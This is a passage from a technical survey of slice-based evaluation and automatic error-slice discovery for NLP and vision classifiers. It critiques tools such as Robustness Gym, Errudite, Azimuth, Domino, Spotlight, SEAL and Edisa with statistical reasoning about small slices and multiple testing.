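The exact rule matters because a search for the word "not", for instance, misses "never" and "wasn't". Tenney and colleagues used this search on the development set of SST, the film-review collection, and found 56 sentences. Their BERT model labelled all 56 correctly, whereas the BERT model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested labelled 91.5% of film-review sentences with a negation correctly. The models were different and the rules may have been too, so it's unclear which accounts for the gap.

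### Where the attribute comes from

An attribute can come from four places:

- Metadata is information stored alongside the text, such as the correct label or the website a review came from.
- Properties of the text include its length, a negation or a person's name. A program can count words reliably, but to find names it needs another model, and that model's mistakes put some sentences in the wrong slice.
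- The output of the model under test supplies attributes such as the predicted label or the confidence.
- Human judgement is necessary for attributes such as sarcasm, which no simple rule detects.

When a slice is defined by the model's output, that definition can largely determine the score. Low-confidence predictions are usually less accurate, as they should be if confidence is informative. In the toxic-comment example from the previous section, the classifier's accuracy on the comments it labels toxic is its precision, and its accuracy on the comments whose correct label is toxic is its recall.

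### Pronouns and occupations

Tenney and colleagues used slices to look for gender stereotypes in a coreference model. Their test sentences came from Winogender, a dataset of 720 sentences built from 120 templates. Each template has a male, a female and a neutral version of the pronoun, and each version appears with either a specific participant such as "customer" or the word "someone". For example, one template produces "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she". The pronoun refers to the customer in both.

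The researchers selected occupations in which women make up less than 25% of workers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, then split the sentences by pronoun and by correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. LIT's online tutorial, *Gender Bias in Coreference*, reports 91% and 37% for the same analysis, with an overall accuracy of about 63%. It doesn't explain why the male figure differs, but the gap is large in both versions.

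Both slices contain the same sentences apart from the pronoun, so the length or difficulty of the sentences can't explain the gap. But the model may not have learned which jobs men usually do, since a model that rarely linked "she" to any occupation would produce the same two figures. Testing occupations in which most workers are women would help distinguish these explanations. A stereotype should reverse the gap there, as it did when Ribeiro and colleagues replaced "doctor" with "secretary".

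Rudinger warns in *Winogender schemas* that the sentences can demonstrate gender bias in a system but can't prove its absence, so a small gap on Winogender would not show that a model is unbiased.

### How much a small slice can show

Suppose that each of the two pronoun slices had 24 sentences, a size that would fit both percentages, with 20 correct in one and 9 in the other. How far could such figures be from the model's true accuracy on sentences of this kind? The Wilson interval gives a range. If the model is right on a share p of n examples, the interval is

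[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the examples are a random sample, about 95% of the intervals computed this way contain the true accuracy.

If a model gets 24 of 30 examples right, p is 0.8 and the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. With 240 right out of 300, the interval narrows to between 75% and 84%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many examples, which are hard to find when the attribute is rare.

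For the two slices of 24 sentences, the intervals would be 64% to 93% and 21% to 57%. They don't overlap, so the gap would be convincing even at that size. The same formula can be used to check whether the 100 negated reviews in the previous section are enough to prefer model B to model A. The interval is 50% to 69% for A's 60 correct answers and 71% to 87% for B's 80, so B's lead on these reviews is probably real. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because the interval for BERT's 56 correct answers out of 56 starts at 94%, which would allow one error in every 16 sentences.

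The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but sentences from one template are not. A model that misreads one version of a Winogender sentence will probably misread the others, so the interval is too narrow.

### Robustness Gym

One slice is easy to check by hand, but a developer may want to check hundreds. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, describe a toolkit for this. It brings together four kinds of evaluation that had previously needed separate tools:

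- Subpopulations are groups of existing examples, such as film reviews under 50 words.
- Transformations are altered copies of examples, for instance with synonyms in place of some words.
- Attacks are alterations designed to make the model fail, such as adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review.
- Evaluation sets are other datasets, or examples that someone writes for the purpose, such as film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

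Goel and colleagues call the set of examples that any of the four produces a "slice". Under the definition above, only a subpopulation is a slice, because the other three usually add text that wasn't in the evaluation set.

The toolkit builds a slice in two steps. It first computes extra information about every example, such as its grammar or the names in it, and saves the results because this step can be slow. A "slice builder" then uses the saved information to select examples. For instance, to look for gender bias in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a user can request every example whose second sentence contains "her" or "she". A more experienced user can write a scoring function, such as the difference in length between the two sentences, and select the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

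Users can save a collection of slices as a "test bench", which other people can run on their own models, and the software produces a report with the score for each slice. Goel and colleagues had found that developers rarely published evaluation results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In September 2020 they examined all 3,301 models on the site. Of these, 2,133 had a "model card", a page that describes the model, but only 922 of the cards had any text, and only 197 models (6.0%) had a card with any evaluation results. Some of the other developers may have published results elsewhere, for example in a paper.

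### Three hours and 172 slices

Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit with the team responsible for Salesforce's commercial sentiment model. One team member joined a three-hour video call, and one of the researchers operated the software on a laptop. They could send text to the model and see its predictions but had no access to its internals.

The team's main concern was bias, so they started with slices for nine identity-sensitive words and found no drop in performance. On slices for topic words, performance dropped by up to 18%. It also fell by 6% when they simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public sentiment dataset. In all, they tested 172 subpopulations and found that performance "degraded significantly" on 12 of them. Afterwards the team member gave the toolkit the top rating for ease of use, but this is weak evidence because a researcher had operated it.

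Finding 12 weak slices among 172 is less impressive than it sounds. A test at the 5% level flags a difference that doesn't exist 5% of the time. If none of the 172 slices truly differed from the rest of the data, such tests would still flag about

172 × 0.05 = 8.6

of them. If the tests looked for differences in both directions, about half of these false alarms would be apparent drops. Goel and colleagues report no significance test for the 12 slices, so it is unclear how many of the drops are real.

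An 18-point drop can occur by chance if the slice is small. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on every kind of text. If each slice has 30 examples, about 1% of slices would score at least 18 points below that by chance, which is one or two slices out of 172. If each slice had 300 examples, almost certainly none would.

Statistical corrections reduce false alarms. They use the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the slice doesn't truly differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 172 tests, a slice counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 172, or about 0.0003. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it will miss real faults in small slices.

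The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

p_k ≤ k × 0.05 / 172

Then it flags the first k slices. Under certain assumptions about how the tests are related, false alarms make up no more than 5% of the flagged slices on average. To flag 12 slices, it would need the twelfth p-value in the list to be at most about 0.0035. This method probably suits most developers better than Bonferroni, because they will look at each flagged slice anyway and can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

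Any correction has to count every slice the developer looked at, including those that seemed uninteresting, and few people keep count while clicking through an interactive tool. The developer can avoid this problem by searching freely in one half of the evaluation set, then testing only the suspicious slices on the other half. With 12 suspicious slices, the expected number of false alarms at the 5% level is 0.6 instead of 8.6.

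Fresh data also gives a less biased estimate of each gap. The worst of 172 slices probably scored low partly by chance and partly because of a real weakness, so its score will tend to improve on new examples. But splitting the data halves every slice, including those that already have few examples.

### Entity linking and summaries

Sample size was less of a problem in Goel and colleagues' study of entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia page. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first "Lincoln" refers to a car company and the second to a city in Nebraska. The researchers tested services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and three academic systems on 100,000 name mentions. Amazon's service only finds names, so they added a simple rule for matching them to pages.

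Every system did much better on popular entities than on rare ones. An academic system called Bootleg led overall, 12 points ahead of Microsoft, which was more than 16 points ahead of the other commercial services. But Google beat Microsoft by more than 11 points on the most popular entities, so a buyer's choice could depend on whether the text mostly mentions popular or rare entities. Goel and colleagues point out that Bootleg's performance may have looked consistent across slices partly because they took the slices from the paper that introduced Bootleg. The two papers also share an author, Christopher Ré.

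On a second dataset, AIDA, a program that always chose the most popular candidate beat all three commercial services by 1.7 points. It did badly on the same slices as the services, such as sentences about American basketball and football. Goel and colleagues infer that the services tend to return the popular answer instead of using the context. The overall scores would not have suggested this explanation, because systems with similar scores can fail on different examples.

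For summaries, they compared seven systems on news articles. They defined slices with formulas that use the article and the reference summary:

abstractiveness = 1 − (share of the reference's word sequences that occur in the article)

distillation = 1 − (share of the article's word sequences that occur in the reference)

All seven systems scored worst on the examples with the highest distillation. On the most abstractive examples, T5 and Lead-3, a program that copies the first three sentences of the article, each scored 9 points below their own average. Goel and colleagues found it surprising that such different systems fail on the same examples, and they suspect that the metric doesn't capture some real differences between them.

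Part of the similarity arises because the slices and the scores both depend on the words in the reference. The metric, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with the reference. In the abstractive slice, many of the reference's words don't occur in the article, so a program that copies from the article can't score well. T5 can choose its own words, but to score well it would have to choose the same new words as the person who wrote the reference. When a slicing function and a metric use the same inputs, some of the gaps between slices result from how the two are calculated.

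### Errudite

In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) object to the usual way of studying errors, in which a researcher reads a sample of a model's mistakes and sorts them by apparent cause. In ten papers that did this, the samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors and often covered less than 5% of the total. The labels were also vague, since a label like "long questions" can mean different things to different readers.

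Their tool, Errudite, replaces such labels with a query language. A query combines parts of an example, such as the question q, the correct answer g and the model's prediction p(m), with functions that measure them. The query length(q) > 20 selects questions of more than 20 tokens, and ENT(g) == ENT(p(m)) selects cases where the correct answer and the prediction are the same type of entity, such as a person. Because the query is exact, another researcher can run it on a different model and get a comparable slice.

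Wu and colleagues demonstrate the method on BiDAF, a network that answers questions by marking a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it named the composer of a 1996 version. Four of the ten experts in their user study suspected that BiDAF recognises the type of answer it needs but gets distracted by other entities of that type. The query for this suspicion adds one condition at a time:

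| Questions selected | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The correct answer is an entity | 80% |
| The passage also contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| The prediction is also of that type | 88% |
| The prediction has no overlap with the correct answer | 0% (192 questions) |

The third row suggests that distractors are not a serious weakness for BiDAF, since accuracy barely falls when they are present. A researcher who read only errors might conclude the opposite from the 192 questions in the last row, which make up 5.7% of all BiDAF's mistakes. Wu and colleagues also cite the 88% as a sign that BiDAF handles distractors well, but that figure is weaker evidence. An exactly right prediction is practically always of the right type, so requiring the right type removes almost only wrong predictions, and accuracy has to rise.

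Errudite can also rewrite every example in a slice. To test whether distractors had caused the 192 mistakes, Wu and colleagues replaced each wrong answer in the passage with the symbol "#". BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 91 cases and another wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it still selected the same place in the passage, which now contained "#". Wu and colleagues conclude that distractors confuse the model in many of the cases it gets wrong.

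The 91 corrections may have a simpler explanation. Removing a model's first choice forces it to take another, and the second choice will often be right, whatever caused the mistake. Wu and colleagues could have checked this by making the same replacement where the wrong answer was of a different type from the correct one. If about half of those predictions also became correct, the shared type would not be the explanation.

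The user study gave the clearest evidence that error types need exact definitions. The ten experts read a published description of errors in which the answer had imprecise boundaries, then wrote queries to reproduce that group. Their slices ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One expert accepted predictions that were off by up to two tokens at either end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer. Yet on average they rated the accuracy of their work at 4.8 out of 5. A reported share of "boundary errors" is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to identify them.

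In a second task, the experts explored BiDAF freely and reported an average of 2.1 findings each. They rated the query language 4.8 for usefulness but the rewriting rules only 3.6, and some worried that the edits might have unintended effects. The sessions lasted 90 minutes. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much these experts would have found with their usual methods.

The approach also works for questions about images. Wu (2022), in *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, gives the example of a model that correctly answers a question beginning "How many people" but fails on one beginning "How many brownish". The user can select every question with an adjective after "How many", then delete the adjectives and see whether the answers improve. The query searches the text of the questions, so the contents of the images don't need to be labeled.

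### Azimuth

Users of Errudite have to think of a query, whereas Azimuth, which the software company ServiceNow released in April 2022, comes with slices already defined. It works only with text classifiers and uses fixed rules to label examples with attributes that Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2022) call "smart tags". Some tags mark very short texts or sentences without a verb. Others mark examples whose closest neighbours belong to a different class, predictions that change when the tool slightly alters the text, or predictions with high uncertainty.

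A dashboard lists the model's performance for each tag, label and prediction, and clicking on a row opens the examples behind it. Users can then mark an example for an action, such as relabelling it, removing it or adding similar examples to the training data. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues interviewed practitioners and found, among other problems, that too many options left people unable to choose, so the team changed the design.

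Azimuth treats a weak slice as a possible sign of faults in the data as well as in the model. If a classifier does badly on examples whose neighbours belong to another class, those examples may be mislabelled, or the two classes may overlap so much that no model could separate them. Retraining the model on the same labels wouldn't help in either case. But a dashboard with dozens of rows can produce the same false alarms as the 172 slices, especially since tags such as "high uncertainty" pick out examples where lower scores are expected.

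### What else differs in the slice

A gap that survives every statistical test can still have a different cause from the one in the slice's name. Take model A again, and suppose that its 1,000 reviews divide by length as follows:

| | Short reviews | Long reviews | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 810 of 810 correct | 45 of 90 correct | 95% |
| Negated | 20 of 20 correct | 40 of 80 correct | 60% |

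The model is right on every short review and half of the long ones, whether or not they contain a negation. The 35-point gap between plain and negated reviews exists only because most negated reviews are long. Adding short sentences such as "not good" to the training data would probably not help.

Some of the results on entity linking and summaries are open to similar doubts. Google's score on AIDA fell from 54.1% on sentences where every entity was capitalised to 38.2% where none was, and Microsoft's fell from 66.0% to 35.7%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the services rely on capital letters to find names. That is plausible, but sentences with uncapitalised entities may be unusual in other ways. Similarly, the "most distilled" summarisation examples may just be long articles, because the share of an article that ends up in its summary tends to fall as the article gets longer.

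Splitting the slice by a second attribute, as in the table, rules out one rival explanation at a time. It also produces smaller slices, here one of only 20 reviews, and can't account for an attribute that nobody measured. A controlled edit works better where one is possible. For example, someone could lowercase the capitalised entities in the AIDA sentences and run the services again, keeping everything else about the sentences the same. Winogender already makes this kind of edit, since it changes only the pronoun.

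### Requests that fit several slices

A sentiment classifier has one task, so all its slices divide the same kind of input. A general-purpose model may receive the request "Translate this contract and tell me if clause 4 is risky", which is a translation task, a legal question and probably a long document. Assigning this prompt to one category would be arbitrary, but an evaluator can record a yes or no for each attribute and count the prompt in every slice it fits.

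*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) uses such a table for a narrower task, in which a model turns a request into an automated workflow. The researchers first read the mistakes of the model they were using and noted which features of the correct workflows seemed to cause trouble. They then marked every sample 1 or 0 for each feature and put the models' scores next to the marks. They can now compare a new model's scores feature by feature without rereading the outputs, and they add a feature if the existing ones don't account for its failures.

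Tempura, a tool described in Wu's dissertation, predates general-purpose chatbots. It groups queries by replacing some of their words with categories. A query can belong to several groups, as "How old is Bill Gates" fits both "how old is [person]" and "how [adjective] is Bill Gates".

Overlapping slices make it harder to separate causes. If most legal prompts are also long, a low score for legal prompts may be due to their length. With a table of ones and zeros, an evaluator can fit a weighted sum:

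score ≈ b_0 + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + … + b_n f_n

where f_j is 1 if the prompt has feature j. The weight b_j estimates how much the score changes with that feature when the others stay the same. The estimate is only useful if the data include enough long prompts that aren't legal and legal prompts that aren't long, and the formula assumes that the effects simply add up.

Language models can now do some labelling that once required people. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a model reads each incorrect answer, identifies the first major error and gives it a short title. The software then groups the titles into at most 25 categories by default, in up to three layers. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, collects several independent labels for the same case and has a model pick the most common one, counting different wordings of the same idea as one label. Voting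 reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that most of the labels share.

Error categories also lack a denominator. If 40 failures are categorized as "misread a date", the model may be bad at dates, or the evaluation set may contain thousands of dates that the model read correctly. Wu and colleagues found this problem in the 192 distractor mistakes. To get an error rate, an evaluator has to label the requests, including those the model handled well.

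The evaluator still has to choose the attributes in every method that states them in advance. *iSEA* (2022) objects that this requires someone who knows the subject well enough to guess what causes the errors, and its tool automatically searches for the slices where the model performs worst.

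## Automatic discovery of slices where a model fails

A search over attributes can find a weakness only if the data record the attribute that the failures share, and often they don't. For example, some classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a model often errs on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. If the records don't mention drains, a search over attributes can't isolate these patients.

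Text has the same problem, even though a program can search every word. It can find all the reviews that mention frozen custard in a second, but it's much harder to find all the reviews in which a customer expected a bad evening and had a good one, because no single word marks them.

Slice discovery tries to find groups of examples where a model fails, without anyone choosing an attribute in advance. A program looks for similar examples that the model tends to get wrong, then a person or another model works out what they have in common.

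### The problem in formal terms

Let S = 1 mean that an example belongs to some slice and S = 0 that it doesn't. Eyuboglu and colleagues define a model's performance on the slice as degraded if

average performance where S = 1 < average performance where S = 0, minus ε

They measured performance by accuracy and set the margin ε at 10 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy outside the slice would have to score below 80% inside it to count as failing there.

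A slice discovery method receives the trained model and a labelled evaluation set, and returns several slicing functions ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on. These functions can use the correct label y as well as the input x. The method succeeds if, for every true slice S_u, it has returned some function ψ_v with

P(S_u = 1 | ψ_v(x, y) = 1) > β

In other words, more than a share β of the examples that the function selects must belong to the true slice.

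A program could trivially find a slice with poor performance by putting all the model's errors into one group, where accuracy would be zero. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also require a slice to be coherent, meaning that its examples share a concept that a person who knows the field would recognise. The formula tests whether a method recovers the true slices, which researchers assume are coherent, but it doesn't measure coherence itself. Researchers can therefore use it only where they already know the true slices. It also doesn't measure completeness, so a function that selects only 10 examples passes if all 10 belong to the slice, even if the slice has 1,000 members.

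### Domino's three steps

Domino embeds the examples, groups them and describes the groups in words.

For photographs, the first step uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. One network turns images into vectors and the other does the same for phrases, and training places the vectors of matching images and phrases close together. CLIP is likely to represent specialised data poorly, so for X-rays and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on examples paired with doctors' reports.

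The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates the properties of each. Let z_i be the vector of example i, y_i its correct label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. Within group j, the vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around a centre, and each label and each prediction has a fixed probability. The program looks for the groups that maximise

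Σ_i log Σ_j [ P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ ]

where P(S_j) is the share of the data in group j. Ordinary clustering would use only the first two factors. The last two make the model "error-aware", because examples with the same label and the same prediction also have the same type of error, or none. The exponent γ sets how much this counts.

Suppose a classifier predicts "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky (the numbers here are invented). In group 1, mostly such false alarms, 90% of the photographs have the correct label "no bird" and 90% have the prediction "bird". In group 2, mostly correctly recognised birds, the figures are 10% and 90%. For the sky photograph, the label and prediction factors multiply to 0.81 in group 1 and 0.09 in group 2, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the groups are the same size and the photograph's vector fits group 2 a hundred times better,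 the photograph goes to group 2 at γ = 1. At γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the ratio becomes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and the photograph goes to group 1.

A high γ therefore favours groups whose members share one type of error, even if they look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices seem incoherent and to raise it when the model doesn't underperform on them. The user still has to judge coherence by eye.

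Domino fits 25 groups to the whole evaluation set, including the parts that the classifier handles well. It keeps the groups with the largest gap between predictions and correct labels, summed over the classes c:

Σ_c |P(ŷ = c | S_j) − P(y = c | S_j)|

Group 1 scores |0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9| = 1.6. A group with equal numbers of false alarms and misses would score 0, however many errors it contained. Domino starts each group from a single cell of the confusion matrix, which makes such mixtures less likely.

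In the third step, Domino averages the vectors in the slice, subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose vector t gives the highest value of

t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of bird photographs might simply be "bird". For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia.

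### A test with planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models with known weaknesses, so they created them, much as Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text. They built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and at least one slice on which the classifier did badly. The slices were of three types:

- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
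- A correlated slice contains the examples that break a pattern in the data, such as collapsed lungs without a drain.
- A mislabelled slice is a subclass in which each label has a 1% to 30% chance of being wrong.

| Data | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG signals | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

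Their score was precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. A method got credit for whichever of its slices matched best, although a real user wouldn't know which slice that was.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that earlier methods found at most 23%, and they give the improvement as 12 percentage points rather than 13, presumably because of rounding.

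The gain depended on the type of slice. On rare and mislabelled slices of natural images, the mixture model had an average precision of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method. Correlated slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings. On those with natural images, the mixture model did worse than a much simpler baseline, which divides the data by the cells of the confusion matrix.

CLIP's training on language also helped less than one would expect from the design. CLIP raised precision by 9 points over BiT, a network trained on images alone, with simulated predictions on natural images, but the two did equally well with trained classifiers. Both were nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own last layer, which earlier methods had commonly used.

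The often-quoted figure that Domino gives a slice's exact name in 35% of settings comes only from natural images. Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlated slices and 39.0% of mislabelled slices. The correct name was among the top ten phrases about half the time.

The 36% may understate what Domino can find, because a trained classifier can have real weaknesses besides the planted one, and finding those didn't count. But every planted slice came from existing labels or metadata, so a user with access to them could have found it by filtering. Automatic discovery is worthwhile for finding slices nobody has recorded, and such a test can't include those.

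Domino described the slices in natural language, but the classifiers it examined worked on images and brain signals, not text.

### Spotlight and the Spanish reviews

A year earlier, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, had tried a simpler method on both images and text. Their method, which inspired Domino's mixture model, looks for one region at a time in the model's last hidden layer. Each example has a hidden state x_i and a loss ℓ_i, a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. The "spotlight" has a centre μ and a value τ that sets how narrow it is, and it gives each example the weight

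k_i = max(1 − τ ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

An example at the centre has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0 with distance. The program moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, with Σ k_i ≥ S

The minimum size S prevents the spotlight from shrinking to the single worst example. For text, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 5% of the data. To find another region, the program lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

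The researchers ran the spotlight method on 20,000 Amazon reviews, using a sentiment classifier built by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2. The patterns were hard to see from reading the reviews in each spotlight, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent there. The list for the first spotlight included "que", "como" and "las" because its reviews were in Spanish. The classifier, trained only on English sentences, consistently labelled them negative. A language detector would also have found these reviews, but only if someone had thought to run one.

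The other results are less clear. D'Eon and colleagues describe the second spotlight as long-winded reviews of novels, but its top words were "super", "wearing", "job" and "prefer", which don't suggest novels. The third, on customer service, had more relevant words, such as "returned" and "unfortunately". On questions about Wikipedia articles, the spotlights identified the topics "packet switching" and "civil disobedience", which had the highest average losses, but revealed little else. The researchers call this result ambiguous.

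Even so, the spotlights were more useful than a list of the classifier's worst mistakes. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a review that said "one star is too high" but was rated four or five stars.

### SEAL and group names from GPT-3

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to describe groups of texts on which a classifier does badly. It takes the texts with the highest losses, typically the top 1% or 2%, and clusters them by their representations in the classifier's last hidden layer. It then puts each cluster's texts into a prompt and asks GPT-3 for a short, precise label. Clusters of more than 25 texts tended to get generic labels such as "restaurant reviews", so the tool keeps splitting clusters above that size.

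Rajani and colleagues then measured accuracy on all the reviews in the evaluation set that matched a label. The table shows some of their results for DistilBERT and for ALBERT, another variant of BERT.

| Data and model | Label from GPT-3 | Matching reviews | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ALBERT | Club reviews | 574 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Yelp, ALBERT | Dentist reviews | 69 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
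| Yelp, ALBERT | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Amazon, DistilBERT | Eragon book reviews | 28 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Amazon, DistilBERT | SD card reviews | 13 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | Reviews of movies starring "Bill" | 644 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The largest gaps are in the smallest groups, where they are least reliable. An accuracy of 0.72 on 11 reviews means three errors. The tool built the groups from high-loss reviews and then measured accuracy on the same evaluation set, so some or all of those three errors may have produced the group's label in the first place. This is a much weaker explanation for the result on 574 club reviews, because a cluster of 25 reviews could account for fewer than half of that group's errors. Testing on a fresh set of reviews would show whether the gaps in the small groups are real.

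Some group names revealed mislabeled reviews. Groups named "trashy movies" and "terrible food" contained reviews that the dataset had marked as positive, and the model's negative predictions were right in many of these groups. Like the high-loss reviews that d'Eon and colleagues found, these groups show that a slice with many "errors" may need new labels instead of a better model.

### Why text is easier to describe but no easier to group

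Domino relies on a network trained on pairs of images and text to describe a slice of photographs. For a slice of text, a program can count words, as d'Eon and colleagues did, or give the examples directly to a language model. The language model can describe the slice in any phrase, whereas Domino has to choose from a fixed list.

People can scan twenty photographs much faster than they can read twenty reviews. A language model will usually produce a label for a list of texts even when they have little in common, so a fluent label doesn't mean the group is coherent.

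Coherence depends mainly on the vectors. If a model fails on two texts for the same reason but their vectors lie far apart, a clustering method will put them in different groups. Sarcastic reviews of a dentist and a film, for example, share a tone but almost no words. The labels in the table above are nearly all topics, and a topic may not be the cause of the errors. The label "Frozen custard reviews" doesn't explain why those reviews are hard to classify. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test tasks that require understanding "semantic phenomena or function word", a category that would include many failures on negation.

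Their case study came closer to identifying a cause of the errors. A user noticed that some of the highest-loss Yelp reviews contrasted a customer's expectations with what happened. After trying several numbers of clusters, the user found many more reviews in which a place turned out better than expected. The clusters therefore helped to find more examples of a pattern that a person had already noticed.

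### Domino on text

In *Discover, Explain, Improve*, Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022) compared Domino with their own method, Edisa, on nine text datasets. Both methods are mixture models. Edisa replaces Domino's separate treatment of labels with an "error distance", which is the correct label written as ones and zeros minus the model's probabilities. If the correct label is (1, 0) and the model predicts (0.3, 0.7), the error distance is (0.7, −0.7), which gives both the size and the direction of the mistake.

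In one test, each method had to pick out texts that a model would get wrong, without seeing the correct labels. The table gives the percentage of selected texts that the model got wrong, averaged over the datasets. ELECTRA is another model similar to BERT.

| Method of selection | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| Lowest confidence | 51.3 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
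| Domino | 50.7 | 46.7 | 37.7 |
| Random choice | 31.2 | 31.6 | 18.1 |

On average, Domino did slightly worse than selecting the model's least confident predictions. It beat that baseline mainly on toxic comments about gender, race or religion. The comparison is a little unfair to Domino because its slicing functions normally use the correct label. The models may also have been weaker than usual. BERT misclassified 21.9% of randomly chosen SST-2 examples, about four times the error rate that Devlin and colleagues reported for the larger BERT.

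To test whether the slices were coherent, Hua and colleagues mixed mistakes that shared a feature, such as a negation or a mention of a religion, with randomly chosen texts. They checked how well each method's error slices isolated the mistakes with that feature. The average F1 was 0.29 for Edisa and 0.28 for Domino, so neither method isolated them reliably.

Some of the groups they show are convincing. In a task on judging grammar, one group contained sentences with misplaced prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on", and another contained faulty superlatives, such as "That's a kindest answer that I ever heard". These sentences share no topic, so text methods can sometimes find grammatical patterns. But the benchmark explains slices by testing 38 features listed in advance, so it can't explain a slice using an attribute its designers didn't think of.

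By the end of 2022, researchers had tried slice discovery on text mainly for classifiers, most often for sentiment. In 2025, *BehaviorBox* still described earlier methods as focused on image classification and "a few constrained natural language tasks".

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A developer who sees a slice has to guess what it represents before acting on it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these guesses are correct. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and asked 15 computer science students to describe slices of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The slices came from Domino, a similar method named PlaneSpot, or a random selection of the model's errors. Participants saw 20 photographs per slice and didn't know which method had produced it.

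For each description, Johnson and colleagues collected a new sample of matching photographs and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points below the model's accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
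|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The lead was substantial, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were still wrong. Users found both methods' slices easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were not clearly more likely to be correct.

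A slice's coherence was a poor predictor of whether a participant's description of it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot.

A method that selects for errors can produce a slice that misrepresents the group it seems to stand for. Suppose a model misses 20% of stop signs, whether or not it has snowed. In 200 snowy photographs of stop signs, it will miss 40. If the method gathers 20 of those misses, it produces a coherent slice, "stop signs in snow", on which the model's accuracy is zero, even though snow makes no difference to how often the model fails.

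The participants also disagreed with each other. Three people saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed.

The study measured whether people understood a weakness, not whether they could fix it. Its participants had no way to check their guesses, and several wanted to see more photographs from outside the slice. A developer can check a guess by turning it into a slicing function, as in the previous section, and testing it on examples that the discovery method hasn't seen. SEAL partly does this by measuring accuracy on all matching reviews, but it reuses the original errors.

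The results may not apply to text. People might do worse with reviews, which are slower to read, although a written label could help.

### Later methods, up to 2026

Some later work tries to measure coherence without planted slices. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, connect each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and count the connections inside a slice. With q_ij = 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise, the compactness of a slice is

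(1 / number of examples in the slice) × Σ q_ij

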